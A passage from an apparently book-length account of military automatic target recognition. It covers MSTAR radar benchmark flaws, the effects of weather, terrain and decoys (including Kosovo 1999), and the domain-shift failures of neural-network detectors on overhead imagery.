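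Tests by Novak and colleagues on MSTAR images from Huntsville show why. The researchers trained the template matcher on one vehicle of each type and tested it on others. The top row is closest to a standard test, because those vehicles differed little from the ones in the template library. The library had no templates for the HMMWV, a light American utility vehicle, or the M35 truck, so the correct answer for both was "unknown". The percentages were calculated from the published counts.

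| Test vehicle | Correct at 0.3 m | Correct at 0.5 m | Correct at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other BMP-2s and M2s, with minor differences | 98% | 92% | 49% |
| T-72 without side skirts | 98% | 96% | 51% |
| T-72 with fuel drums on the rear | 85% | 85% | 37% |
| M35 truck, not in the library | 98% | 95% | 69% |
| HMMWV, not in the library | 77% | 25% | 9% |

The missing skirts made no difference at the finest resolution, but the fuel drums raised the error rate from 2% to 15%. Round metal drums probably reflect radar strongly enough to change the pattern of bright points. Worrell, Parker and Bryant likewise report that vehicles of the same type differed significantly in radar images, but only for some types. They found that templates combining several variants helped, but this method requires images of those variants.

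The kind of error also changed with resolution. At 0.3 m, the matcher returned "unknown" for every image of the T-72 with drums that it failed to recognise, so an analyst would at least know to look again. At 1 m, it gave the wrong type for 48% of them.

A bigger weakness was the matcher's handling of vehicles missing from its library, such as the HMMWV. At 0.5 m resolution the average score was 84.1%, but the matcher labeled three-quarters of the HMMWV images as another vehicle, most often the M113 personnel carrier. Civilian traffic would contain many vehicle types that no military library includes. The M35 truck caused far fewer errors at the same resolution, so a test with that truck as the only unknown vehicle would not have revealed the problem.

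### Why high standard scores predicted so little

A score near 100% on the standard test shows that software can recognise a few particular vehicles again from a slightly different angle. In most cases the test images show the same individual vehicle, at the same site, as the training images. Hundreds of images per type make the score look precise, but they cannot show how much a second vehicle of that type would differ.

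The collection site could also help software identify a vehicle. In the usual ten-type version of the test, the BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and T-72 images come from Huntsville and the other six types from Eglin. Software that recognised only the ground could therefore narrow ten possible answers to four or six. This is a possible spurious cue, like sunshine in the tank story, and researchers later tested whether neural networks use it.

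The ten-type test also leaves out the search for vehicles, because its images are already cropped, and it includes no vehicles outside the ten types. The public images contain none of the American combat vehicles in Novak's study, so outside researchers could not use them to measure how often software mistook an M2 for a T-72.

Dudgeon thought, more generally, that running software over large data sets might give little insight into situations the data did not represent. He thought template matching could work well when developers knew the target's radar image and the background was uniform, but not when vehicles varied, were partly hidden or stood among many other man-made objects. A standard test score measures performance in the easier conditions, not how fast it will fall as conditions get harder.

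### How MSTAR became the benchmark

The public MSTAR images gave developers the kind of shared library that the contractor behind the 1966 tank experiments had asked for. The images were free and reliably labeled, and they came with a simple rule for dividing them. Anyone with a computer could compare a new method with older ones without access to a radar or a tank.

Researchers quickly began using the MSTAR images. The Air Force Research Laboratory publicly released a list of publications that had used them up to October 2003 (AFRL, 2004), and Wise and colleagues put the number at 150.

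Wise and colleagues, who worked with the laboratory, tried to steer this research towards harder problems. They said that training data might not fully represent the conditions of use, and called this a fundamental difficulty. In August 2003 they released AdaptSAPS, a set of programs that turned the MSTAR images into ten "missions". A developer began with only 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 images of the easiest clutter. Later missions introduced other vehicles, harder clutter and objects that resembled targets, including a truck and a bulldozer.

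AdaptSAPS showed the images one at a time and revealed the correct answer after each, so the software could adjust as it went. Its score combined how well the software separated targets from other objects with how well its stated probabilities matched the results, which made it an early test of calibration. The design assumed that analysts would always supply the right answer, but in the field, software that learned from an analyst's mistakes could get worse.

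By mid-January 2004, 41 people had downloaded AdaptSAPS from the laboratory's website. The ordinary test remained far more popular, and most research on recognising ground vehicles by radar still used the MSTAR images. The Air Force Research Laboratory later produced radar images of ten vehicle types by simulation, and made each synthetic image to match a measured one from the MSTAR flights.

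## Why recognition failed when terrain, weather and targets changed

By the late 1990s, developers had seen so many systems fail outside their own test images that they began to catalogue the causes. Timothy Ross, who had helped to evaluate MSTAR, and colleagues (1999) set out a scheme in *SAR ATR: So What's the Problem?* that sorts operating conditions into three groups:

- **Target.** The type and version of the vehicle, its attached equipment, the position of its turret and hatches, and any damage.
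- **Environment.** The slope and roughness of the ground, vegetation, snow, and nearby objects that hide the target or overlap it in the image.
- **Sensor.** The radar's frequency, resolution, polarisation, noise and viewing angle.

The side that flies the radar controls most of the sensor conditions and can test them in advance. Its planners cannot control the weather, but they can find out what it is. The enemy controls many of the target conditions and has a strong incentive to change them.

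Researchers later used the scheme more narrowly. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes "extended" test conditions as changes in depression angle, moving parts and vehicle version. None of these belongs to the environment group, so software can pass the usual extended tests without being tried on images of snow or a new kind of terrain.

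### Heat, snow, leaves and sunlight

A thermal camera shows a parked vehicle only if the vehicle is warmer or colder than the ground around it. Metal and soil heat and cool at different rates. If a tank is warmer than the ground for part of the day and colder for the rest, the two reach the same temperature twice a day, typically in the morning and the evening. Engineers call this thermal crossover. Different parts of a tank cross over at different times, so for a while the camera may show only a patch of it.

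Ratches and colleagues measured how much contrast recognition programs need to detect targets. In the Army's tests of eight programs, detection held up until the contrast fell to between four and seven times the sensor's noise. Below a ratio of about five, detection rates fell steeply for the programs with the fewest false alarms. Others kept detecting targets at lower contrast only because their developers had lowered the detection threshold and accepted many more false alarms. The programs used very different methods, and nobody could explain why they all failed at nearly the same ratio.

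If the camera's noise is 0.2 °C, a ratio of five means a contrast of 1 °C. If the contrast changes by 3 °C an hour as it passes through zero, it stays within 1 °C of zero for 40 minutes, and a recogniser that works well at noon will miss most parked vehicles during that time. The Army measured the ratio at which detection fails using its scale model landscape, not at dawn in the field, so the measurements don't show how long a real crossover lasts.

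Radar has no crossover, but water affects it strongly. Wet soil reflects more of the pulse than dry soil. Dry snow lets most of the pulse through, while melting snow absorbs much of it. Thomas Nagler and Helmut Rott (2000) used this absorption to map melting snow from satellites, marking places where the echo had lost at least 3 decibels, or half its power.

Changes of that size affect a detector that compares each point with its surroundings, as Lincoln Laboratory's did. In the earlier example, a vehicle on smooth grass scored 4 and passed the threshold of 3.5. The table shows how water could change that result, assuming the mean and standard deviation rise and fall together.

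| Condition | Vehicle | Ground mean | Standard deviation | Score | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | 22 | 10 | 3 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Soaked ground, echo doubled | 22 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | No |
| Melting snow on the ground only | 22 | 5 | 1.5 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Melting snow on the vehicle too | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | No |

Melting snow can make a vehicle easier or harder to find, depending on whether the crew has brushed the snow off, so a developer can't allow for weather by subtracting a fixed amount from the detection rate.

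Foliage weakens a radar pulse on the way down and again on the way back. If a canopy lets through a tenth of the power each way, a vehicle's echo is only a hundredth as strong as it would be in the open. MSTAR's radar used waves about 3 cm long, which leaves and twigs scatter readily. Longer waves pass through more easily, and in 1995 a Navy P-3 aircraft collected images with an experimental radar that used them. But tree trunks reflect long waves well, so a forest adds thousands of bright points to the image. Leaves also change optical images, as the Tomahawk's engineers had found.

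Changes in sunlight alter an optical image even when nothing on the ground has moved. At the latitude of Kosovo, the noon sun stands about 71° high in midsummer and 24° in midwinter, so the shadow of a tank 2.2 m high grows from 0.8 m to 4.9 m, which is longer than the tank is wide. Software built on summer pictures would have no examples of this long winter shadow. A radar supplies its own illumination, so its operator can set the direction and length of the shadows by choosing the flight path.

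### Viewing angle and resolution

Dudgeon noted that the speckle in a radar image of a vehicle changes far more with viewing angle than the vehicle's outline does. Speckle occurs when several reflecting surfaces fall within one resolution cell and their echoes reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the exact distance each has travelled.

A simple case shows how sensitive this is. Take two equal reflectors a distance d apart, side by side as seen from the radar, so that their echoes arrive in step and add up. When the vehicle turns by a small angle, one reflector moves farther away than the other. The echoes cancel once the round trips differ by half a wavelength λ, which happens at an angle (in radians) of

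angle = λ / 4d

With a wavelength of 3 cm and reflectors 30 cm apart, a rotation of 0.025 radians, or about 1.4°, can turn a bright point dark. The Lincoln Laboratory system stored one template for every 5° of rotation, so a bright point could fade and return between two neighbouring templates. Most recognisers therefore treat speckle as random and allow for it statistically. Dudgeon warns that a simple matcher that ignores speckle will produce mismatches.

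Finer resolution usually helps recognition. In the tests that Ratches and colleagues describe, detections fell as pixels grew coarser, but in heavy clutter a template matcher also did worse at the finest resolution than at a middling one. They attribute this to difficulty separating the vehicle's edges from the objects beside it. A sharper sensor records more detail in the bushes around a tank as well as in the tank itself, and the software has to tell them apart.

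Changes to the vehicle itself affect recognition by altering the same bright points and outlines, as the fuel drums on the T-72 showed. Damage can alter them more than extra equipment does, because a burned-out tank may have lost its turret or tracks. The damage may also barely show on camera, so another crew may report the tank and attack it again.

### Desert, forest and town

Developers usually modeled the background statistically, which works reasonably well only on uniform ground. Even there, the normal distribution they often assumed for convenience predicts too few very bright points.

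Assuming a normal distribution can understate the false-alarm rate by a factor of several thousand. Under that assumption, a detector with 1 m pixels that reports any point more than five standard deviations above the mean produces about 0.3 false alarms per square kilometre. But the power of pure speckle follows an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean, so the same threshold lies at six times the mean. The share of points above it is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, which gives about 2,500 false alarms per square kilometre. Averaging neighbouring pixels greatly reduces this number, but the example shows why a calculated rate could not replace a measurement over real ground.

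Different terrain also produces different kinds of false alarm. In a thermal image of a desert at night, rocks that have stored the day's heat can look like vehicles. In a forest, gaps, trunks and edges can cause false alarms. Towns are the worst for radar, because walls and streets meet at right angles and reflect the beam straight back, as the corners of a tank do. Towns are also full of vehicles that are not targets.

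Buildings also hide targets from radar. A radar sorts echoes by distance, so the top of a building, which is nearer to the aircraft than its base, appears to lean towards the sensor and covers the ground in front. The building also casts a radar shadow behind it. When the radar looks down at 30°, a building 20 m high obscures about 12 m of ground in front and 35 m behind. A tank parked in a street between two such buildings may leave no usable trace from that direction. The aircraft can look along the street instead, but only if somebody has a reason to check it.

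SAIP's developers had already seen false alarm rates vary as a result. Project Maven's models later lost accuracy in the same way when they were moved between regions.

### A million cases

These conditions multiply. Suppose a developer wants one image of every combination of 10 vehicle types, 72 headings, 5 viewing angles, 5 turret positions, 10 equipment variants and 6 backgrounds:

10 × 72 × 5 × 5 × 10 × 6 = 1,080,000

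The 17,096 target images in the public MSTAR release would cover less than 2% of these cases, even if each image showed a different one. Counting each case separately for dry, wet and snow-covered ground would raise the total to 3.24 million, and one image of each would still not show how individual vehicles of the same type differ.

An aircraft can circle a field and collect all 72 headings at 5 viewing angles without anyone touching the vehicles. But a ground crew would have to set up the vehicles 300 times to cover every turret position, equipment variant and background, even with all ten in the field together. At one arrangement a day, this would take most of a year.

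Software can avoid some of this work by estimating the views between those it has. How safe this is depends on how smoothly the image changes from one view to the next.

| Condition | Can software interpolate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and overall brightness | Yes | It can rescale the image |
| Outline and shadow length | Mostly | Both follow from geometry, until one part hides another |
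| Thermal contrast | Yes, but this may not help | The value in between may be zero |
| Turret angle | In part | The outline changes gradually, but radar bright points come and go |
| Speckle | No | It can change within a degree or two |
| Fuel drums, hatches and other equipment | No | An image halfway between two states matches neither |
| Type of vehicle or background | No | Nothing connects a forest to a car park by small steps |

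If interpolation lets the developer manage with 12 headings and 3 viewing angles, the total falls tenfold to 108,000, but the crew still has to make 300 arrangements. Interpolation works well mostly for conditions that were already easy to collect.

Dudgeon describes two other ways to reduce the number. The software can estimate conditions that change the image profoundly, such as heading and turret angle, as part of recognition, and it can ignore those with a tiny effect. The model-based method that MSTAR used goes further, because it stores parts instead of combinations. Ten vehicle models with ten equipment variants each and six background models make 116 descriptions, from which a computer can calculate any of the million images as needed. The difficulty then lies in the models, because a model that engineers check against one T-72 describes that tank, and other T-72s in the field may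 differ considerably from it.

All of these methods depend on the developer knowing what to vary. An enemy who wants to deceive the sensor will look for a variation the developer did not include.

### Decoys in Kosovo

*An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (Dudgeon and Lacoss, 1993) tied the growing interest in ATR to the need for precision strikes in limited wars. NATO fought such a war over Kosovo in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. Yugoslav forces dispersed their vehicles, hid them in woods and buildings, and put out decoys. *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, a Newsweek investigation by John Barry and Evan Thomas (2000), described guns made of logs on old truck wheels, a missile launcher made from the metal-lined paper of milk cartons, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting 300 yards from a real one.

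How many tanks NATO destroyed has been in dispute ever since. The main figures count different things.

| Number | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | The Pentagon, June 1999 | Tanks thought destroyed |
| 181 | NATO, September 1999 | Strikes on tanks that pilots had reported |
| 93 | NATO, September 1999 | Reported strikes on tanks that a second source supported |
| 26 | NATO, September 1999 | Wrecks found on the ground and counted as tanks |
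| 14 | Newsweek, May 2000 | The same wrecks without 12 self-propelled guns |
| 13 | The Yugoslav army | Its own tank losses |

Newsweek accused the Air Force of suppressing the ground survey. General Wesley Clark, who had commanded the campaign, and the Pentagon stood by the figure of 93. They argued that wrecks gave only a minimum, because Yugoslav troops had had time to remove damaged vehicles before the survey team arrived. This is a fair objection, and a tank can also take a hit without becoming a wreck. But the original claim was about tanks destroyed, and the evidence on the ground supports a number much closer to 14 than to 120. The Yugoslav figure is consistent with this, though Yugoslavia had an obvious motive to keep it low.

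It is less clear how much of the gap decoys explain. NATO attributed only 9 of the 181 reported strikes to decoys. Another 19 were repeat strikes on a vehicle already counted, and 60 had no second source. A bomb leaves little of a wood and plastic tank, so some of those 60 could also have been decoys. Even if all of them were, decoys would account for 38% of the reported strikes. Duplicate counting and optimistic damage reports must have contributed too.

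People interpreted most of these images. Pilots used binoculars or targeting-camera displays, and analysts studied drone video and reconnaissance photographs. The case is therefore evidence about the limits of imagery as well as of machines. For much of the campaign, aircraft stayed above about 15,000 feet, roughly 5 km from their targets. At that distance the unaided eye resolves about 1.5 m, so a tank 3.5 m wide spans just over one cycle under the Johnson criteria, enough to detect a vehicle half the time. Identifying the model takes more than five times as much detail. Binoculars or a targeting camera can supply that detail, but a decoy with the right outline may still be mistaken for a real vehicle.

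A decoy only has to imitate what the sensor measures. Painted plywood can pass for a tank in a photograph, but a decoy needs a heat source to look real in a thermal image and metal in roughly the right places to look real on radar. A commander who checks a suspected tank with two kinds of sensor forces the enemy to build a more elaborate decoy, though the enemy can do that too. Patterns designed to mislead neural networks are a later version of the same idea.

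Recognition software would have had no special protection against the Yugoslav decoys, and its test scores would not have revealed the problem. A false alarm rate measured over ordinary clutter depends on the number of rocks and trucks in the area, but an enemy can choose how many decoys to add. In the earlier garrison example, 32 of the system's 33 detections were tanks. If the garrison also set out 40 decoys that triggered the software as often as real tanks did, precision would fall from 97% to 49%, even if the software, weather and terrain stayed the same.

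### Did the early systems only lack data and computing power?

A simpler rival explanation for all these failures is that developers at the time understood the problem well enough but had too few images and computers that were too slow, and that these limits have since gone away. Pierson writes that the recognisers of the 1980s and 1990s were sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, but that computer vision is now mature and the remaining obstacles are mainly institutional.

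Ratches and colleagues describe Aladdin, a compact processor developed for DARPA that could run recognition software on images of 128 by 128 pixels at 30 frames a second. These images had about a sixth as many pixels as the modest television picture they use as an example. They also report that early designers chose which features to measure by intuition, without analysing the scene or the physics of the image, and that performance fell significantly when the targets or surroundings differed from those used in training. A program that learned its features from a very large and varied set of images could correct both faults.

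In the Army's comparison of people and software, people named the right model about twice as often from identical images. The images therefore contained information that the software failed to use, so the gap was not due to the sensor, and better software might close it.

This argument fails when the sensor never captured the necessary information. Dudgeon gives the example of two targets that look the same in a particular sensor's data. No algorithm can tell them apart from that data alone, and money spent on trying would be better spent on a different sensor. Some recognition failures therefore occur because the data lacks the necessary information, and others because the algorithm fails to use information that is there.

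| Cause | What more data and computing can do | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, viewing angle, turret | Fill in most of the missing views | Chance effects of speckle |
| Known equipment and versions | Add examples of each | Changes nobody has photographed |
| Terrain, season, snow | Add images from more places and dates | Places and weather outside the collection |
| Thermal crossover | Use weaker contrast, or combine several frames | Moments with no contrast at all |
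| Coarse resolution | Sharpen the image and use context | Detail the sensor did not record |
| Foliage and buildings | Recognise a vehicle from the part that shows | Vehicles that are entirely hidden |
| Decoys | Learn the flaws of known decoys | New decoys, and copies good enough for that sensor |

Most of the individual failures measured before 2000 belong in the middle column. The rival explanation is therefore largely right about why those systems did so badly, but wrong if it means that there were no other obstacles. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues still listed unfamiliar imaging conditions, different sensors, changes to the target and partial concealment among the things a radar recogniser must handle. Their list does not measure how often current systems fail, but it suggests that larger data sets had not solved these problems.

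More training data helps only while it resembles what the sensor will record. Pierson calls for continuous retraining to keep up with adversaries' modifications and deception. Each round needs correctly labelled pictures of the new modification or decoy, so somebody must first recognise it without the software's help.

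## Neural networks trained on overhead images, 2012–2026

By 2012 developers had far more images and computing power than the builders of SAIP and MSTAR. That year Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won ImageNet, a competition to label ordinary photographs, with a convolutional neural network trained on 1.2 million of them. Others soon adapted such networks to satellite images, and *You Only Look Twice* (2018) reported locating objects only about five pixels across. Results since 2012 bear on the claim that earlier recognisers failed mainly because they lacked data and computing power.

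### How a convolutional detector learns

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel under the filter by the weight over it and adds the products. For example, a filter three pixels square might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over even ground with a brightness of 10, the sum is 0. Where that ground meets the left edge of a tank hull with a brightness of 22, the sum is 3 × (22 − 10) = 36. The same nine weights can therefore mark the left edge of a bright object anywhere in the image, whereas a perceptron had to learn each position separately.

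The next layer of filters works on the output of the first and can combine edges into corners. Later layers combine corners into larger shapes, and the last one gives a score for each type of object. A detector also estimates a box around each object.

Nobody designs the filters. The network processes a labelled example, measures the error L in its answer, and calculates backwards through the layers how much each weight w contributed. It then adjusts every weight by a small step η:

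new w = w − η × (change in L per unit change in w)

This method, backpropagation, solves the problem of training the lower levels, which had held back two-level designs in the 1960s.

The designer of a 1980s infrared recogniser chose to measure an object's length and height, and SAIP compared candidates with stored pictures. A convolutional network instead learns what to measure from labelled examples. This avoids bad guesses by the designer, but the network can still learn spurious cues, as a perceptron could.

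### The search for Chinese missile sites

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) described one of the clearest successes. A University of Missouri team took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained it on satellite images of only 94 Chinese missile sites, all outside the search area. For contrast, they added 376 images of ground 5 km from a site. The team shifted, mirrored and rotated the 94 images and added black-and-white copies, producing 893,376 versions. These taught the network to ignore a site's position in the image and its orientation, but added no new sites.

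The search covered about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China:

1. Software cut the imagery, at 1 m per pixel, into 19.7 million overlapping squares.
2. The network scored each square and kept the 9,278 that it rated at least 99% likely to contain a missile site.
3. A clustering program merged neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate locations and discarded isolated ones.
4. A person looked at each candidate and accepted or rejected it with a keystroke.

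The area contained 16 known sites, including two that people found during the study. The table compares the assisted search with an unaided visual search, whose time is adjusted to the same area.

| | Unaided search | Assisted, novices | Assisted, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 students, about 700 hours' experience each | 4 | 2 |
| Average time | 57 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites found | 85% | 86% | 94% |
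| Precision | 95% | 95% | 100% |

The novices worked 81 times faster than the more experienced students and did equally well. Their time of 42 minutes excludes computer time, which included about 13 hours to run the network and about 23 hours to prepare the training images and train it. The saving was therefore in human labour, as NPIC had wanted in the 1960s.

Only 15 of the network's 2,079 candidates were real, a precision of 0.7%, so the result would have been poor without people to check them. The precision was this low although the network had averaged 98.2% accuracy on Chinese images held back from training. Its false alarm rate was 0.02 per square kilometre, but missile sites are so rare that false detections far outnumbered real ones. The rate varied almost sevenfold between the ten blocks into which the team divided the area. The novices could check all the candidates because each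 took little more than a second to judge.

The software also caused one of the misses. The network detected the site with 99.999% confidence, but the clustering program discarded the detection because no neighbouring square had scored highly enough. All six assisted searchers missed the site, which all three unaided searchers had found.

Missile sites suit this method unusually well. A typical one has four to six launch pads in a ring or semicircle, often joined by roads. A launcher parked in a wood lacks this layout. The sites in the study were up to about 250 m across, and one 200 m wide covers more than 30,000 pixels at 1 m per pixel, compared with 25 for a tank. The pads also stay in place when the launchers leave, which helps detection but meant that the team could not always tell an active site from a disused one. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday,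 Davis and colleagues, 2020), a later study, combined detections of a site's separate components.

### What public datasets leave out

The Missouri team could start from an open list of missile sites, but few types of military target have such a list. Developers who lack their own images often use public datasets such as xView. NGA and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental assembled the dataset to encourage new methods for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). The dataset contains more than a million labelled objects in 60 classes, across 1,400 square kilometres of satellite imagery at 0.3 m per pixel (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, *xView*, 2018).

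The only tanks among xView's classes are storage tanks. *cofga* (2021) counts about 280,000 vehicles in xView, but they are cars, trucks, buses and the like. A network can learn from them what vehicles look like from above, but it needs other images to learn what a T-72 looks like. The classes also vary widely in size, from hundreds of thousands of examples in the largest to fewer than 1,000 in the smallest, according to *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025).

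xView marks each object with an upright rectangle, which includes some of the ground. If a tank 7 m long and 3.5 m wide stood at 45° to the image edges, its rectangle would be 7.4 m square and 56% of it would be ground. A network trained on such rectangles has plenty of opportunity to learn the background.

The images in DOTA, another widely used aerial dataset, are concentrated in certain places and periods, according to *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026). A good average score on DOTA may therefore be weak evidence of how well a detector works in other regions.

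### Recognising MSTAR vehicles without the vehicle

More than half of studies on radar target recognition still use the MSTAR dataset, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Networks now score about 99% on MSTAR's standard test. For the 2026 preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Mousa Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel image and trained ConvNeXt, a modern network, on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

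The vehicle's shadow probably explains little of this. A tank's shadow is about 8 m long at the test angle, so part of it would often have remained visible when Shaya blanked out a square only 64 pixels wide (about 13 m, since MSTAR pixels are about 0.2 m apart). The score was only slightly higher with that square, at 74.9%.

Most vehicle types appear as one vehicle at one site in both the training and test images, so networks could identify a type from the ground around the vehicle. Schumacher and colleagues had already shown in 2004 and 2005 that several recognisers scored well by using ground that was identical in both sets.

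A network that could only tell Huntsville from Eglin would name about 20% of the vehicles correctly, so the tested network must also have used finer differences within each site. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points to the texture of the ground and the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to that of its surroundings. The full collection details are not public, so the exact cause is uncertain.

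A network that can use the ground alone might still rely on the vehicle when both are visible. In Shaya's test, the central part of the image was enough for 98.5% accuracy. But earlier experiments that he summarises suggest that ordinary networks do use the ground, which is the error described in the tank story. When Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from images given to a trained network, accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Some of that drop may have come from the blank areas, which were absent from the training images. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the ground with other ground, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.

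### A newer radar dataset

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. Over nearly two years, they used a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, a wood and two areas of open ground. This produced 97,375 distinct pictures; the published total of 194,324 counts each picture twice, once in each of two map projections. Most flights took place on dry nights with little wind, so researchers cannot use the dataset to test recognisers in rain or snow.

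The table gives the accuracy of two networks when one condition differs between training and testing. SARATR-X is a large model that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| Change between training and testing | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar band, from X to the shorter Ku waves | 88.4% | 89.2% |
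| Polarisation | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Depression angle, 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Vehicle heading, from one 60° sector to all others | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and wood | 16.5% | 19.5% |

The best of the ten methods reached only 33.6% in the new scenes. The scene test had fewer training images than the standard test, but this explains little of the drop, because scores stayed near 90% in the band test, which had only about 27,700 training images. The standard score is also inflated, because Liu and colleagues divided those images at random, so nearly identical views of the same vehicle can appear in both training and testing.

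Here too, Shaya tested the effect of the ground. His "vehicle" images keep only a square around the vehicle, and his "ground" images blank out only that square.

| Part of the image shown to ConvNeXt | Same scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 87.3% | 30.8% |

The ground contributed to the network's errors in new scenes, and blanking out the distant ground raised accuracy by 8 points, but most of the failure remained. Nearby trees and buildings can hide part of a vehicle or overlap it in the radar image, which blanking out distant ground does not fix. The square kept around each vehicle was also 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle's rectangle was 45, so about two-thirds of each vehicle image was still ground.

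Pretraining on radar images did not stop the model from using the background to identify vehicles. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, scored 4 to 6 points higher than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR, although the two scored almost the same on whole images.

#### Gaps in the training angles

Shaya also varied the depression angles while keeping the number of training images fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy. It might help with a larger total, but he did not test that.

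Adding steep-angle images of only some vehicle types made the network worse at identifying the others. In one experiment, it was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of another ten types only at 15°. When tested at 60°, it identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it was trained without any 60° images. It labelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at 60°. Shaya suggests that it had learned to associate steep views with those 30 types. Template matching had made similar errors with the HMMWV, but this network had been trained on images of the vehicles it misidentified, though only from another angle.

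Such errors can come with high confidence. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* repeats an example that Air Force general Daniel Simpson gave in 2021. A recogniser trained on one view of a missile identified it correctly 25% of the time from another angle, although its reported confidence was 90%. An operator who trusted that figure would expect one error in ten identifications instead of the actual rate of about seven or eight.

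### New regions, sensors and dates

Testers usually score optical detectors by average precision. They lower the threshold step by step, record the precision at each detection rate, and average the results. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes, and a perfect score is 100. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) reported scores equivalent to 20 to 80 for locating vehicles.

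*LEVIRDet* (2026) compared detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. One detector, DEIMv2, appears three times because the researchers used three versions, each trained on a different dataset. SAM3 is a large general-purpose model that finds whatever object the user names. RarePlanes contains satellite images of aircraft.

| Detector | mAP on RarePlanes | mAP on AOSD |
|---|---|---|
| DEIMv2, trained on DIOR | 51.6 | 28.3 |
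| DEIMv2, trained on xView | 29.6 | 11.8 |
| DEIMv2, trained on DOTA | 15.6 | 37.0 |
| SAM3 | 36.9 | 15.5 |
| LEVIRDetNet | 59.9 | 54.6 |

LEVIRDetNet, which was trained on a much larger dataset with 159 categories, did best on both tests. This supports the view that more varied data helps, although LEVIRDetNet's developers ran the comparison themselves. Of the three DEIMv2 versions, the one trained on DOTA scored worst on RarePlanes and best on AOSD, so results on one test would not have shown which training set was best for the other.

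The Missouri team thought that networks trained for a single country might work better than one trained on sites from around the world. Their network for China averaged 98.2% in testing, while the worldwide network, trained on more than 20 times as many sites, averaged 96.4%. But the team tested them on different images, and the Chinese test was easier because the sites looked more alike. The China network's scores also varied by about 3 points between rounds of testing.

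Changing the sensor can reduce accuracy far more. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (Du, Del Prete and colleagues, 2025) tested a pretrained model that had learned to detect clouds in Sentinel-2 images, with pixels of 10 to 20 m, on data for the Kanyini satellite, whose pixels are 75 m wide. The model classified only 39.8% of image tiles correctly. After its final stage was retrained on labelled images from the new sensor, accuracy rose to 97.2%. For floods, the same change of sensor slightly improved the results even before retraining. Clouds and floods are much larger than vehicles, and retraining could not make a tank identifiable in an image with 75 m pixels.

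*GeoCrossBench* (2025) tested pretrained models on wavelength bands they had not been trained on. Accuracy dropped substantially when some of the bands were new and much further when all of them were. Models trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as those built for satellite images.

The evidence on changes over time is thinner. *Segment Anything for Satellite Imagery* (2025) trained a model to outline farm fields in images from 2023 and tested it on images from early 2024. Its score fell only slightly, from 17.1 to 16.2, but both scores were low and the images came from the same region. The result does not show how well a vehicle detector trained on summer images would work in snow.

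#### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, so in principle an analyst could use them to search for a new type of target without training a detector. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, tried this with several models, including a version of Google's Gemini. Without extra training, the models did poorly at detecting and locating cars in aerial images. The cars were large enough to recognise, since each pixel covered 12.5 cm and a 4.5 m car was 36 pixels long. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor results to a shortage of aerial images in the models' training data. Newer models may do better, but one cannot infer that from their scores on ordinary photographs.

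For radar, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trains a model on captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". It keeps MSTAR's standard division of the images into training and test sets, so a high score would have the same weakness as earlier ones.

### Synthetic images of rare targets

Developers can make their own training images when real ones are scarce. Under VIGILANT 2, an Air Force programme that began in 2018, the software company Kitware was to build three-dimensional models of objects and use them to train recognisers for targets that no satellite or drone had photographed. As with ACRONYM, the models cover every viewing angle, but if analysts guess a new weapon's shape wrongly, every training image will contain the same mistake.

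Liu and colleagues write that simulated radar images differ from measured ones in the background, the speckle and the way the vehicle reflects the pulse. One simulated collection contains 63,900 images of vehicles, ships and aircraft, but none in which a complicated background partly hides the target. A network trained on it could learn the simulator's quirks as easily as earlier networks learned the ground in MSTAR. RarePlanes also includes synthetic images, and *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors* notes a gap between those and real ones.

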